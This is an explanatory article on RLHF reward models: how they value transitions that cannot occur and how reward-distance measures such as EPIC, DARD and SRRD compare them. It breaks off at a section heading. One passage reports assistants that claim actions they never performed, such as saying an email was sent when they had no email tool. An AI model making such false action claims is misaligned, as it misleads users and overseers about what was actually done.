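# How learned reward models value outcomes that can never occur

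## Reward models and the ways an outcome can fail to occur

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a piece of behaviour and returns one number for how good it is. Developers fit it to human judgements, most often comparisons in which a person picks the better of two samples, and then train a second system to behave in ways that score highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. When the reward comes from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Companies use RLHF, among other methods, to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

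People can compare only a limited number of samples, but the reward model fitted to their comparisons returns a number for every input of the right format. It scores a robot that vanishes from one room and appears in another, a page of random characters, and a report that a meeting both took place and did not. Some of these scores can never affect what the trained system does, and others can determine it. Sorting them requires separate terms, because "it never happens" can mean at least five things.

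### States, actions and expected return

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a set of states and gives the system a set of actions. After the system takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability τ(s′ | s, a). The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition, and a reward function R assigns it a number, R(s, a, s′). These elements, together with a distribution over starting states and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, form a Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this framework.

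The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy: for each state, a probability for each action. A policy that runs from a starting state traces out a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Suppose a home robot earns 1 for rolling onto its charging dock and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.9, reaching the dock on the third step gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81, and reaching it on the first step gives a return of 1. Policies and environments both involve chance, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average of G over all possible trajectories, weighted by probability. A transition with probability zero adds nothing to this average, whatever reward R assigns it, and the proof that some values are harmless uses this fact.

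The problem arises because R accepts any triple of state, action and next state. If the robot's flat has 1,000 distinguishable positions and the robot has four actions, there are 4 million triples. If each action leads to exactly one next position, the environment can produce only 4,000 of them. A programmer who writes R by hand can set the other 3,996,000 to zero, whereas a network that learns R from data will give them values that nobody chose.

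Text generation fits the same scheme. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition as adding that token to the text. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". The action "blue" then completes the sentence. A special marker ends the text, after which nothing changes. Developers know every part of this process in advance except the reward, which they have to learn from data because a conversation has no equivalent of winning a game.

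Many methods simplify further by treating each prompt as a separate one-step problem, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the reward model gives the finished reply a single score.

### From comparisons to a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. While a system practised, software showed a contractor pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The contractor chose the better clip or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare, taking three to five seconds on average. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most tasks, and people judged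 less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The software left pairs that a contractor could not compare out of the data, but the fitted reward function still gave each of those clips a number.

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(x) and r(y) be the scores of two samples. The chance that a person prefers x to y is then

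P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The Elo system in chess similarly estimates the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

Fitting the model means choosing r so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For n recorded comparisons, each with a winner wᵢ and a loser lᵢ, the developer maximises

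(1/n) Σ log σ(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ)).

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a pair from PRISM, a data set of people's judgements on the replies of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Training on this pair raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the other, and the more the current scores favour the Zuma answer, the stronger this effect is.

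The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted probability the same, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero. For language models, annotators usually compare replies to the same prompt, so a developer could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the fit. A score of 5 for a reply to one question and a score of 2 for a reply to another therefore do not, on their own, show which reply is better.

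Developers usually build a reward model for text from an existing language model. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, the network condenses the prompt and reply into a list of features φ, 4,096 numbers long for a model such as LLaMA 7B, and the score is a weighted sum of those features, r = η · φ. Fitting the weights η is then a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two replies in each comparison. Larger projects train the whole network along with the weights.

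### Training a language model on the score

The standard sequence has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example replies written by people. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model. In the last stage they adjust the language model, now in the role of the policy, so that its replies earn higher scores. The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization, which limits the size of each update. If p stands for a prompt and x for a reply that the policy π produces, the goal is to maximise

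E[r(p, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from the start of the sequence. The KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply is under the policy than under the reference policy, and averages it over the policy's own replies. For a reply that has become ten times more likely, the penalty before averaging is about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref, while a small β lets it move further away to raise the expected score.

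The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, with no real gain in quality. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model, and for some tasks a program can verify the answer. The three-stage version is still the clearest example of what happens when a reward model scores an input that nobody judged.

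### A number for every input

Developers fit a reward model to predict how people choose between samples they have seen, then use it to score whatever a policy produces during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this mismatch between learning a reward by comparing trajectories and using it to train a system may lead to suboptimal policies.

The fitting formula has a term only for each recorded pair, so it does not directly fix the score of an input that appeared in no comparison. For example, suppose the score is r = η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂, where φ₁ records whether a reply answers the question and φ₂ records how far it resembles gibberish. If no reply in the data resembles gibberish, φ₂ = 0 throughout. The comparisons then determine η₁, but η₂ is multiplied by zero in every term, so any value of it fits the data equally well. Its final value depends on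 where training started and on any pressure towards small weights that the developer built in. A page of pure gibberish, with φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 1, still receives the score η₂.

Real networks are more complicated than this toy case because training also changes the features, and the same weights are used for many inputs. A network can therefore generalize sensibly to inputs that only loosely resemble its training data, though how well it does so is an empirical question. The toy case still has a general version for weighted sums, in which comparisons can identify only those directions of η that affect differences in reward.

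Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons of possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward only for possible transitions. Arbitrary changes to the reward that are confined to impossible transitions, called a mask of those transitions, would not affect any of the comparisons.

Comparison data can lack an input because no one was asked about it or because no one could be asked, depending on how the developer collects comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors only clips of the system's own behaviour, so the contractors could never judge an event that the simulator could not produce. An animator could have faked a clip of such an event. With text, anyone can write a false or self-contradictory sentence and ask a person to compare it with another. Most of the gaps in language models' comparison data therefore exist because nobody asked about those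 inputs.

### Five ways of not occurring

The five terms below have different meanings. "Impossible transition" and "unreachable state" are defined relative to the environment, "unvisited" relative to the policy, and "off-distribution" relative to the training data. "Contradictory" applies to descriptions. One event can fall under several of these terms.

An **impossible transition** is a triple (s, a, s′) that has probability zero in the environment. Both states may be ordinary, even though the step between them cannot happen.

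An **unreachable state** is one that no policy can reach from any starting state. In chess, for example, a white pawn can never stand on White's back row, because pawns start one row ahead of it and cannot move backwards. A player could still set up such a board by hand and play on by the usual rules, so the moves out of that position are possible transitions that no real game reaches. Skalse and colleagues count a transition as reachable only if it belongs to some possible trajectory from a starting state, so every impossible transition is also unreachable. Unreachable states are the norm in simulated robotics, where a body with dozens of joint angles and velocities has an enormous space of conceivable configurations. Christiano and colleagues remark that random states in such a space will not be reachable, so they did not assume that they could start their system from an arbitrary state.

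An **unvisited outcome** is reachable, but the policy under discussion never enters it. The home robot could drive down the cellar stairs, but it never does under a policy that always turns round at the cellar door. A different policy in the same house might take it down them. Skalse and colleagues note that an optimal policy may leave reachable states unvisited, but a policy that gives every action some positive probability has a chance of visiting all of them. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so for them "unvisited" has to mean so improbable that no one will ever sample the outcome.

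An **off-distribution input** is unlike the data on which the developer trained the reward model. This is a matter of degree, and it doesn't depend on whether the input can occur. If a developer collects comparisons of English replies only, a reply in Finnish is off-distribution, even if users request Finnish replies every day. Conversely, comparison data from an early, rude version of an assistant may contain many insults. Once training has made the assistant polite, it never outputs insults, so they are unvisited, but they are still well represented in the reward model's training data.

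A **contradictory outcome** is a described outcome that nothing could satisfy, such as a meeting that was both held and not held. No change to the environment, the policy or the data would make the description true, whereas a new environment might make an impossible transition possible, and new data might cover an off-distribution input. The sentence describing a contradictory outcome is still an ordinary string, so a language model can write it, a person can compare it with another sentence, and a reward model can score it.

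### Three examples

The table applies the terms to a teleporting robot, a string of random tokens and a false report about an email. The false report has two rows, one for its text and one for the event it describes, because the text can exist without the event. The last row, a contradictory meeting, is included for contrast.

| Outcome | Ruled out by the environment? | Unvisited? | Off-distribution? | Contradictory? |
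|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot goes from kitchen to bedroom in a single short step | Yes: an impossible transition between two reachable states | Not applicable, since it is unreachable | Yes, if the data come from a real robot | No |
| A reply of random tokens | No | Yes, in practice | Usually | No, it makes no claim |
| The text "I've sent the email" | No | No | Often not | No |
| The sending of that email by a system that has no email | Yes: an unreachable state | Not applicable, since it is unreachable | Not applicable: only the text is an input | No |
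| The text "The meeting took place and did not take place" | No | Depends on the policy | Depends on the data | Yes, in what it describes |

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) write in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that the learned reward for a home robot teleporting across a room is "likely to be arbitrarily incorrect", because the robot's interactions with its surroundings would never produce a similar transition. This mattered to them because an earlier method for measuring the difference between two reward functions pairs states from a data set without checking whether one can lead to the other, and so queries learned reward functions on such jumps.

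Whether the jump counts as impossible depends on how the designer sets up the problem. The robot cannot get from the kitchen to the bedroom in a single step if a step lasts a tenth of a second, but it can if a step lasts a minute. A reward model can also value the jump itself only if its input can represent it. Christiano and colleagues gave their reward function for simulated robots the current observation and action but not the next observation, so a kitchen-to-bedroom jump would have had no value of its own. For Atari games they used the last four observations, which could in principle include an impossible jump.

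The string of random tokens is a different case, because the environment does nothing to prevent it. Each transition in text generation only appends a token, so a language model can reach any string up to its length limit, including "lamp seventeen of of Oslo qua". But if a policy gave each token of a random string a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would be generous, a string of 50 such tokens would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, too low for anyone ever to see it. An untrained network writes strings like this all the time, so whether they occur depends entirely on the policy, which training is meant to change. If the reward model gives some such string a high score, the low starting probability and the KL penalty keep the policy away from it.

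This is generally the case with language models. Text generation has impossible transitions, since no token can rewrite the words before it, but a reward model that scores finished replies never receives one as input. The unreachable states are similarly limited to text that runs past the end marker or length limit and replies to prompts that nobody ever submits. For text, almost all the doubtful scores therefore belong to replies that are unvisited, off-distribution or both.

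In the email example, a user asks an assistant to email a colleague, and the assistant, which has no email tool, replies that it has sent the message. The reply looks ordinary, but no action the assistant can take would put a message in the colleague's inbox, so that state is unreachable. The reply is false but not contradictory, because an assistant with an email tool could truthfully write the same words.

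Such replies are well documented. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chats in which a model confirmed a reminder it could not set, presented invented output as the result of running code, or claimed to have visited a web page. Some users objected, but others did not comment on the claim. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to build a taxonomy of 23 failures, which covers agents that misrepresent their actions. Mittal and colleagues note that Reddit posts cannot show how common a failure is.

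In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how often models make false action claims and empty commitments. A false action claim reports an action as done when no tool call in that turn performed it. An empty commitment is a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or runtime can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends on the deployment, so "I'll email you the summary" is empty only if there is no email tool. They gave five models 293 requests, such as reminders and summaries for the next morning. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made a false claim or an empty promise in 45.9% of their responses. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it was also the judge and so graded its own replies.

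A reward model that reads only the prompt and the reply gives "I've sent the email" the same score whether or not an email went out. Tang and colleagues gave their judge the list of tools and the record of tool calls. An annotator who sees only the conversation has neither, and may well prefer the confident "sent" to an honest refusal, assuming that the colleague now has the message. If so, the reward model learns to give a high score to text that is well inside its training data, and that score reflects the value of an email that no one received.

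## Why values on unreachable transitions leave the best policy unchanged

A reward model can give any value to a transition that no policy can bring about without changing any policy's expected return, because expected return only counts rewards for transitions that the policy has some chance of producing. By contrast, an assistant can write "I've sent the email", so the score of that sentence can affect what it learns to write.

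### Expected return as a weighted sum

Expected return is an average over whole trajectories, but the same total can be worked out transition by transition. Let d(s, a, s′) be the average number of times that a policy π makes the transition (s, a, s′), with later occasions discounted:

d(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s) · π(a | s) · τ(s′ | s, a)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the system is in state s after t steps. The expected return, written J(π), is then

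J(π) = Σ d(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over every triple of state, action and next state.

For an impossible transition, τ(s′ | s, a) is zero, so d is zero under every policy. If the transition is possible but no policy can reach s, P(sₜ = s) is zero at every t, and d is again zero. The product of d and R is therefore zero for any finite R, whether R is 5, minus a million or a random draw.

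If two reward functions differ only by a mask of unreachable transitions, every policy has the same expected return under both. The best policy, the ranking of the others and the gaps in expected return between policies are therefore the same too. The mask does no harm even if training stops well short of the best policy. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because it depends on the policy's probabilities and not on R.

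Unlike unreachable transitions, unvisited transitions can still occur under another policy. They have zero weight under the policy that avoids them and positive weight under the other, so their values affect which of the two policies scores higher.

### The locked vault

Suppose a system begins at Start and makes one choice. The action "left" pays 1, the action "right" pays 0.6, and either one ends the episode. The map also contains a Vault, and the reward function gives 1,000 for stepping into it from Start. The Vault is locked, so neither action ever leads there. For a policy that goes left with probability p,

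J = 1 · p + 0.6 · (1 − p) + 1,000 · 0 = 0.6 + 0.4p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy always goes left. Replacing 1,000 with −1,000 or 1,000,000 does not change the formula.

This holds only if the probability is exactly zero. If going right opened the Vault with probability q, that action would be worth 0.6(1 − q) + 1,000q, which exceeds 1 once q passes about 0.0004. A lock that failed once in 2,400 attempts would make going right the better choice.

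Unlike an error in the 1,000, an error in the 0.6 can change which policy looks best. The best policy never goes right, so it never visits the outcome worth 0.6, but the system could still choose that outcome. A reward model that overestimated its value at 0.9 would do no harm, but one that put it at 1.1 would send the system the wrong way. Even an error of a million on the Vault would not do this, because the system cannot reach it.

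### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out separately how much of the reward function a source of data can reveal and how much of it a given use requires. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, it does not matter which one the developer gets.

Their proof that comparisons reveal the reward of every possible transition is short. Imagine asking a person to compare a single step, (s, a, s′), with a clip of length zero that stays at s and has a return of 0. In the comparison model, the probability p of choosing the step is σ(βR(s, a, s′)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Solving for the reward gives

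R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 1, a person who picks the step over a clip of length zero 73% of the time reveals a reward of about 1. An equation of this kind determines the reward of every possible transition. No possible clip contains an impossible transition, so comparisons don't constrain its value. Nobody shows contractors clips of length zero, so the theorem describes the most that comparisons could reveal rather than what a real data set reveals.

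Comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state reveal less. They fix the reward up to a mask of unreachable transitions and a further change called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping, unlike a mask, changes the rewards of transitions that happen all the time, but in a coordinated way. The home robot earns 1 for reaching its dock on the third step, which gives a return of 0.81 when γ = 0.9. If the four states along its route have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 0, the three rewards change from 0, 0 and 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and −1. The return is then 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.81 · (−1), which is still 0.81. Each later state's potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so over an endless trajectory everything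 cancels except the starting state's potential, which enters as −Φ(s₀) and which no action can affect. In comparison data, the potential must also be equal across all starting states, because otherwise the shift would show up in comparisons between trajectories that start in different states.

### What the best policy requires

Skalse and colleagues define S′-redistribution as any change to a reward function that preserves the average reward of each action in each state, weighted by the probability of each next state. Suppose an action leads to the hall or the cellar with equal probability, and the reward is 2 for the hall and 0 for the cellar. Changing both rewards to 1 keeps the action's average at 1, so the best policy stays the same. A mask of impossible transitions is a special case, since it changes only rewards with zero weight in the average.

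A policy in this framework is a rule for every state, including states it never enters, so a mask of unreachable transitions can change which policies are optimal. Suppose the unreachable Vault contains a lever and a bed. The rewards inside the Vault determine whether it is better to pull the lever or lie down there, and a mask can change those rewards without affecting the best trajectories from Start. Skalse and colleagues prove that any mask of impossible transitions preserves the set of optimal policies, while any mask of unreachable transitions preserves the trajectories of optimal policies.

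The result does not extend to every transition the best policy leaves unvisited. Rewards inside a reachable but unvisited region can vary a great deal without changing the best policy only if the rewards on the way in or out compensate, so that entering never becomes attractive.

Together, these results mean that comparisons leave the reward function uncertain only in ways that don't change which policy is best. A developer with unlimited comparisons could therefore pick any reward function that fits them, whatever value it gives the Vault, and the best policy for that function would also be optimal under the true reward. The same is true for several other kinds of data, including trajectories labelled with their exact returns and demonstrations by experts who choose well but not perfectly.

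The exception is comparisons by people who never make a mistake, and there the failure involves outcomes that do occur. Imagine a game that ends after one step, with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average. From a faultless judge we learn only that 3 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 0, so a reward function with 1.5 in place of 3 fits every answer. Under that function the gamble is worth 0.75, and training would settle on the safe action. A judge who errs in the way the formula assumes, with β = 1, would choose 3 over 1 about 88% of the time but 1.5 over 1 only 62% of the time, so we can infer the size of the gap from these frequencies.

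In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) state a later theorem about the ranking of all policies. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other. The paper assumes that every state is reachable and notes that any unreachable states can be removed from the model. In the example, this means deleting the Vault from the map.

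### Reward functions that ignore the next state

Some reward functions take only the state and the action as input, so they can't give a separate value to an impossible transition from a reachable state, such as the jump from kitchen to bedroom. For the robot's flat, such a function needs 4,000 values, one for each pair of position and action, instead of 4 million. S′-redistribution no longer applies, because the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

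Dropping the next state from the reward function's inputs removes only the values of impossible transitions between states. Unreachable states still have values. For example, R(Vault, pull the lever) is a valid entry in a table of states and actions, and a network will output a value for it.

Skalse and colleagues regard the choice of a reward function's inputs as usually a formality when a designer writes down the task by hand, because extra states can carry any missing information. When the reward is learned from data, the choice is an assumption about what people care about. Suppose the same throw sometimes lands a parcel on the step and sometimes in a puddle. A reward function of state and action can represent only the average of the two results. As long as the dynamics stay fixed, that average is enough to choose the best policy.

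The choice of what the reward depends on also explains why there was little earlier theory about impossible transitions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two earlier studies of learning rewards from demonstrations let the reward depend on the state alone or on the state and action. They argue that letting it depend on the next state reveals structure that those analyses could not capture.

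### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems assume that the environment in which the policy acts has the same transition probabilities as the one that produced the data. Skalse and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that the guarantee can fail completely when these probabilities change.

The theorems also assume unlimited data, in which people have compared each pair of trajectories so often that the exact probability of each choice is known. Real data sets are finite and leave out many reachable transitions. The values of those transitions are as unconstrained as the Vault's, but some policy gives them a positive weight. The theorems also require people to choose exactly as the formula describes, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely.

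A third assumption, exact optimization, matters less for masks than for other changes to the reward. The theorem about optimal policies covers only the best policies, and Skalse and colleagues caution that the algorithms people use in practice often aren't guaranteed to find one. Masks of unreachable transitions are safe even without that guarantee, because they don't change any policy's expected return. Potential shaping also preserves the best policy, but it changes the reward the system receives at each step, which can make the best policy easier or harder to find.

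Finally, a mask by definition changes only the transitions in its set. A programmer can do this exactly by editing a table. A neural network uses the same weights to score possible and impossible inputs, so training meant to change the scores of one can also change the scores of the other.

### A test with random noise

Wulfe and colleagues built a reward function that returned random noise for every infeasible transition and then trained policies on it. They used it to check a method for comparing reward functions, but the experiment also tests the result about masks.

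The experiments used two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the system steers a ball to a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. It earns a reward when the ball reaches the goal, and then the ball and the goal jump to new places. Each episode lasts 400 steps. In Reacher, the system controls a robot arm. It earns a reward for bringing the arm's tip to a target and receives small penalties for distance from the target and for forceful movements.

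For each environment, Wulfe and colleagues wrote down the true reward, then made a shaped version by adding a potential based on the distance to the goal. They also made a noisy version, which kept the shaped reward for transitions that the dynamics allowed and replaced it for all others with a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They trained policies on each version with proximal policy optimization, using five random seeds, and scored all the policies by the true reward. The table gives average returns with standard errors.

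| Reward used in training | Bouncing Balls | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9.61 ± 0.41 | 82.4 ± 1.13 |
| Shaped reward | 12.0 ± 0.20 | 78.4 ± 3.22 |
| Shaped reward, with noise on infeasible transitions | 12.2 ± 0.11 | 83.4 ± 0.68 |

The noise did no visible harm. Policies trained with it scored slightly higher in both environments, but the gaps are too small to show that noise helps. The gap in Bouncing Balls is smaller than its standard error, and the gap in Reacher is about one and a half times its standard error. Most of Reacher's standard error comes from the spread among the runs without noise. Five seeds are too few to rule out a small effect, but in theory the noise should make no difference, because the simulator never produces an infeasible transition and so the training algorithm never receives the noisy values.

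The true and shaped rewards have the same best policies, so exact optimization would do equally well with either. In practice, the results can differ. The first row of the table shows that in Bouncing Balls, training on the shaped reward produced a return of 12.0, compared with 9.61 for the true reward. Shaping helped the training algorithm by giving the system a signal about its progress before it reached the goal.

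Wulfe and colleagues also trained two networks to reproduce the shaped reward, one on real transitions and the other on transitions whose actions and next states were drawn at random from the data. Most of the random transitions involved impossible jumps. Learning good values for them did not improve the policy in either environment. Policies trained on the first network scored 12.0 ± 0.13 in Bouncing Balls and 82.3 ± 1.30 in Reacher, while those trained on the second scored 11.9 ± 0.13 and 80.4 ± 0.86.

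### How the same noise misleads a comparison of reward functions

Values that cannot affect a policy can still mislead anyone who inspects the reward function. A developer may want to check whether a learned reward function is close to a trusted one without training a policy on each, because training is slow and a poor result could come from the training algorithm instead of the reward. Subtracting one function from the other does not work, because scaling and potential shaping can make two functions look very different without changing the best policy.

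Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both kinds of change. They called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, with S and S′ drawn independently of each other. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the term −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The term γR(s′, A, S′) likewise cancels changes in the potential of s′, and the last term removes constant shifts.

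EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized functions over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for functions that differ only in scaling and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites.

The problem arises because EPIC draws S and S′ independently. Even if every transition in the final correlation is possible, the averages in the standard form pair every state with every other. In the robot's flat, each action leads to exactly one of 1,000 positions, so a randomly drawn next position is the right one only once in 1,000 draws. Nearly all the rewards that EPIC averages are therefore for moves the robot cannot make.

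In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues measured an EPIC distance of 0.642 between the true reward and the noisy one on transitions from random actions, and 0.601 on transitions from an expert policy. In Reacher, the distances were 0.529 and 0.221. The shaped reward without noise had a distance of 0 in every case. A developer who relied on EPIC would therefore have rejected the noisy reward, even though it trains policies as good as any in the experiment.

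In Bouncing Balls, EPIC's distances almost exactly match the 0.642 and 0.602 that Wulfe and colleagues obtained by correlating the shaped and true rewards directly, with no attempt to remove shaping. The noise averages zero, so EPIC's averages probably came out near zero and left the shaping in place. This cannot fully explain the Reacher results, where direct correlation gave distances of 0.368 and 0.088, both smaller than EPIC's.

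None of this contradicts the theorem that Gleave and colleagues proved about EPIC. The theorem limits how much return a developer can lose by training on reward function B when A is the true one:

loss ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K grows when the sampled transitions give little weight to those that the best policies make. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large. Gleave and colleagues state that EPIC provides no lower limit on the loss. EPIC fails on the noisy reward in this way, giving a large distance even though the loss is small.

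False alarms become harmful when they hide real differences between learned models. Wulfe and colleagues trained a third network on simulated preference comparisons, in addition to the two trained directly on reward values. The table gives distances from the true reward, measured on transitions from random actions. The DARD columns show their alternative measure, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance.

| Learned reward model | Bouncing Balls: EPIC | Bouncing Balls: DARD | Bouncing Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
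|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward values, real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to reward values, shuffled transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, the preference model produced by far the worst policy, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was smaller than that of the model fitted to real transitions. In Bouncing Balls, the models in the first two rows had EPIC distances of 0.690 and 0.014, though they produced equally good policies. These two models differ mainly in whether the network was trained on impossible transitions.

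### DARD and its limits

DARD keeps EPIC's two stages but draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. For a robot moving through the kitchen doorway, this means checking rewards for other short moves near the doorway instead of jumps across the flat. In both environments, the distance between the true reward and the noisy one was 0, and DARD ranked the preference model last.

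The correction by Wulfe and colleagues requires a model of the dynamics, either the simulator itself or a network trained to predict the next state. The network mostly gave distances similar to the simulator's, though small prediction errors lowered some of the Reacher figures. The last term in the formula can still pair S′ with a state S″ that does not follow it, because S″ is a successor of s′, but the two states are at least close together.

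DARD also does badly where neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward. In Point Maze, where a point moves around a wall to a goal, DARD gave a learned reward function a distance of 0.195 on transitions from random actions, while EPIC gave it 0.015. When the rewards in a neighbourhood are nearly equal, most of what remains after DARD's subtraction is the network's error. Making each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

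In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues add that DARD has no proven limit on the loss from training on the wrong reward function. They also note that EPIC and DARD standardize potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, while their STARC distances standardize both. One version replaces the reward of each state and action with its average over the next states that can follow, adjusted by the value of those states under a fixed policy. Impossible transitions have zero weight in that average, as they do in the expected return, so masking them cannot change the distance. STARC distances also place upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss. Calculating the distances requires estimating the return a policy collects from each state, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

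### Missing values instead of wrong ones

A learned network always returns some number for an impossible transition, whereas a table of recorded rewards has a blank. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies these missing values. If every square in a 10 by 10 grid could lead to every other, there would be at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and end, but a system that moves one square at a time can record fewer than 400 transitions. EPIC's practical formula adds up the recorded rewards but divides by the number there would be if none were missing, so its averages are inaccurate when most are missing.

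One demonstration uses eight states, a constant reward of 1 and random potentials with magnitudes up to 20. EPIC's standard form should give a given transition the same value whatever the potentials are. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of that value was 0 when every transition was recorded, 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

Their remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance or SRRD, extends the standard form to eight terms:

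C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ is the set of states that follow s′, and S₂ is the set that follow s. S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂. In all but the last two terms, one of the paired groups follows the other, so the data are likely to contain the transitions needed. The groups paired in the last two terms need not follow each other, but some of the pairs will still be in the data because S₄ includes all of S₁ and S₃ includes all of S₂.

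Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on how much shaping each method can leave behind, relative to the largest possible standardized reward. If M is the largest absolute potential and Z the largest absolute unshaped reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that hardly any of the transitions that naturally follow one another are missing. Since these are only upper limits, SRRD may not have the smallest error in every case.

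The experiments favour SRRD. On a 20 by 20 grid where the system could move only to adjacent squares, the data covered less than 10% of all combinations. SRRD came much closer than the other methods to rating two versions of the same reward as equivalent, while EPIC did little better than a plain correlation that ignores shaping. Another experiment used a classifier to identify which agent a reward function came from, across seven domains that included StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24. Its advantage was largest on hand-written rewards, many of which Nyanhongo and colleagues had deliberately shaped. They leave random disturbances and other kinds of shaping to future work, so the results do not show how SRRD would handle a network's arbitrary values on impossible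 transitions.

### Why EPIC looks at impossible transitions

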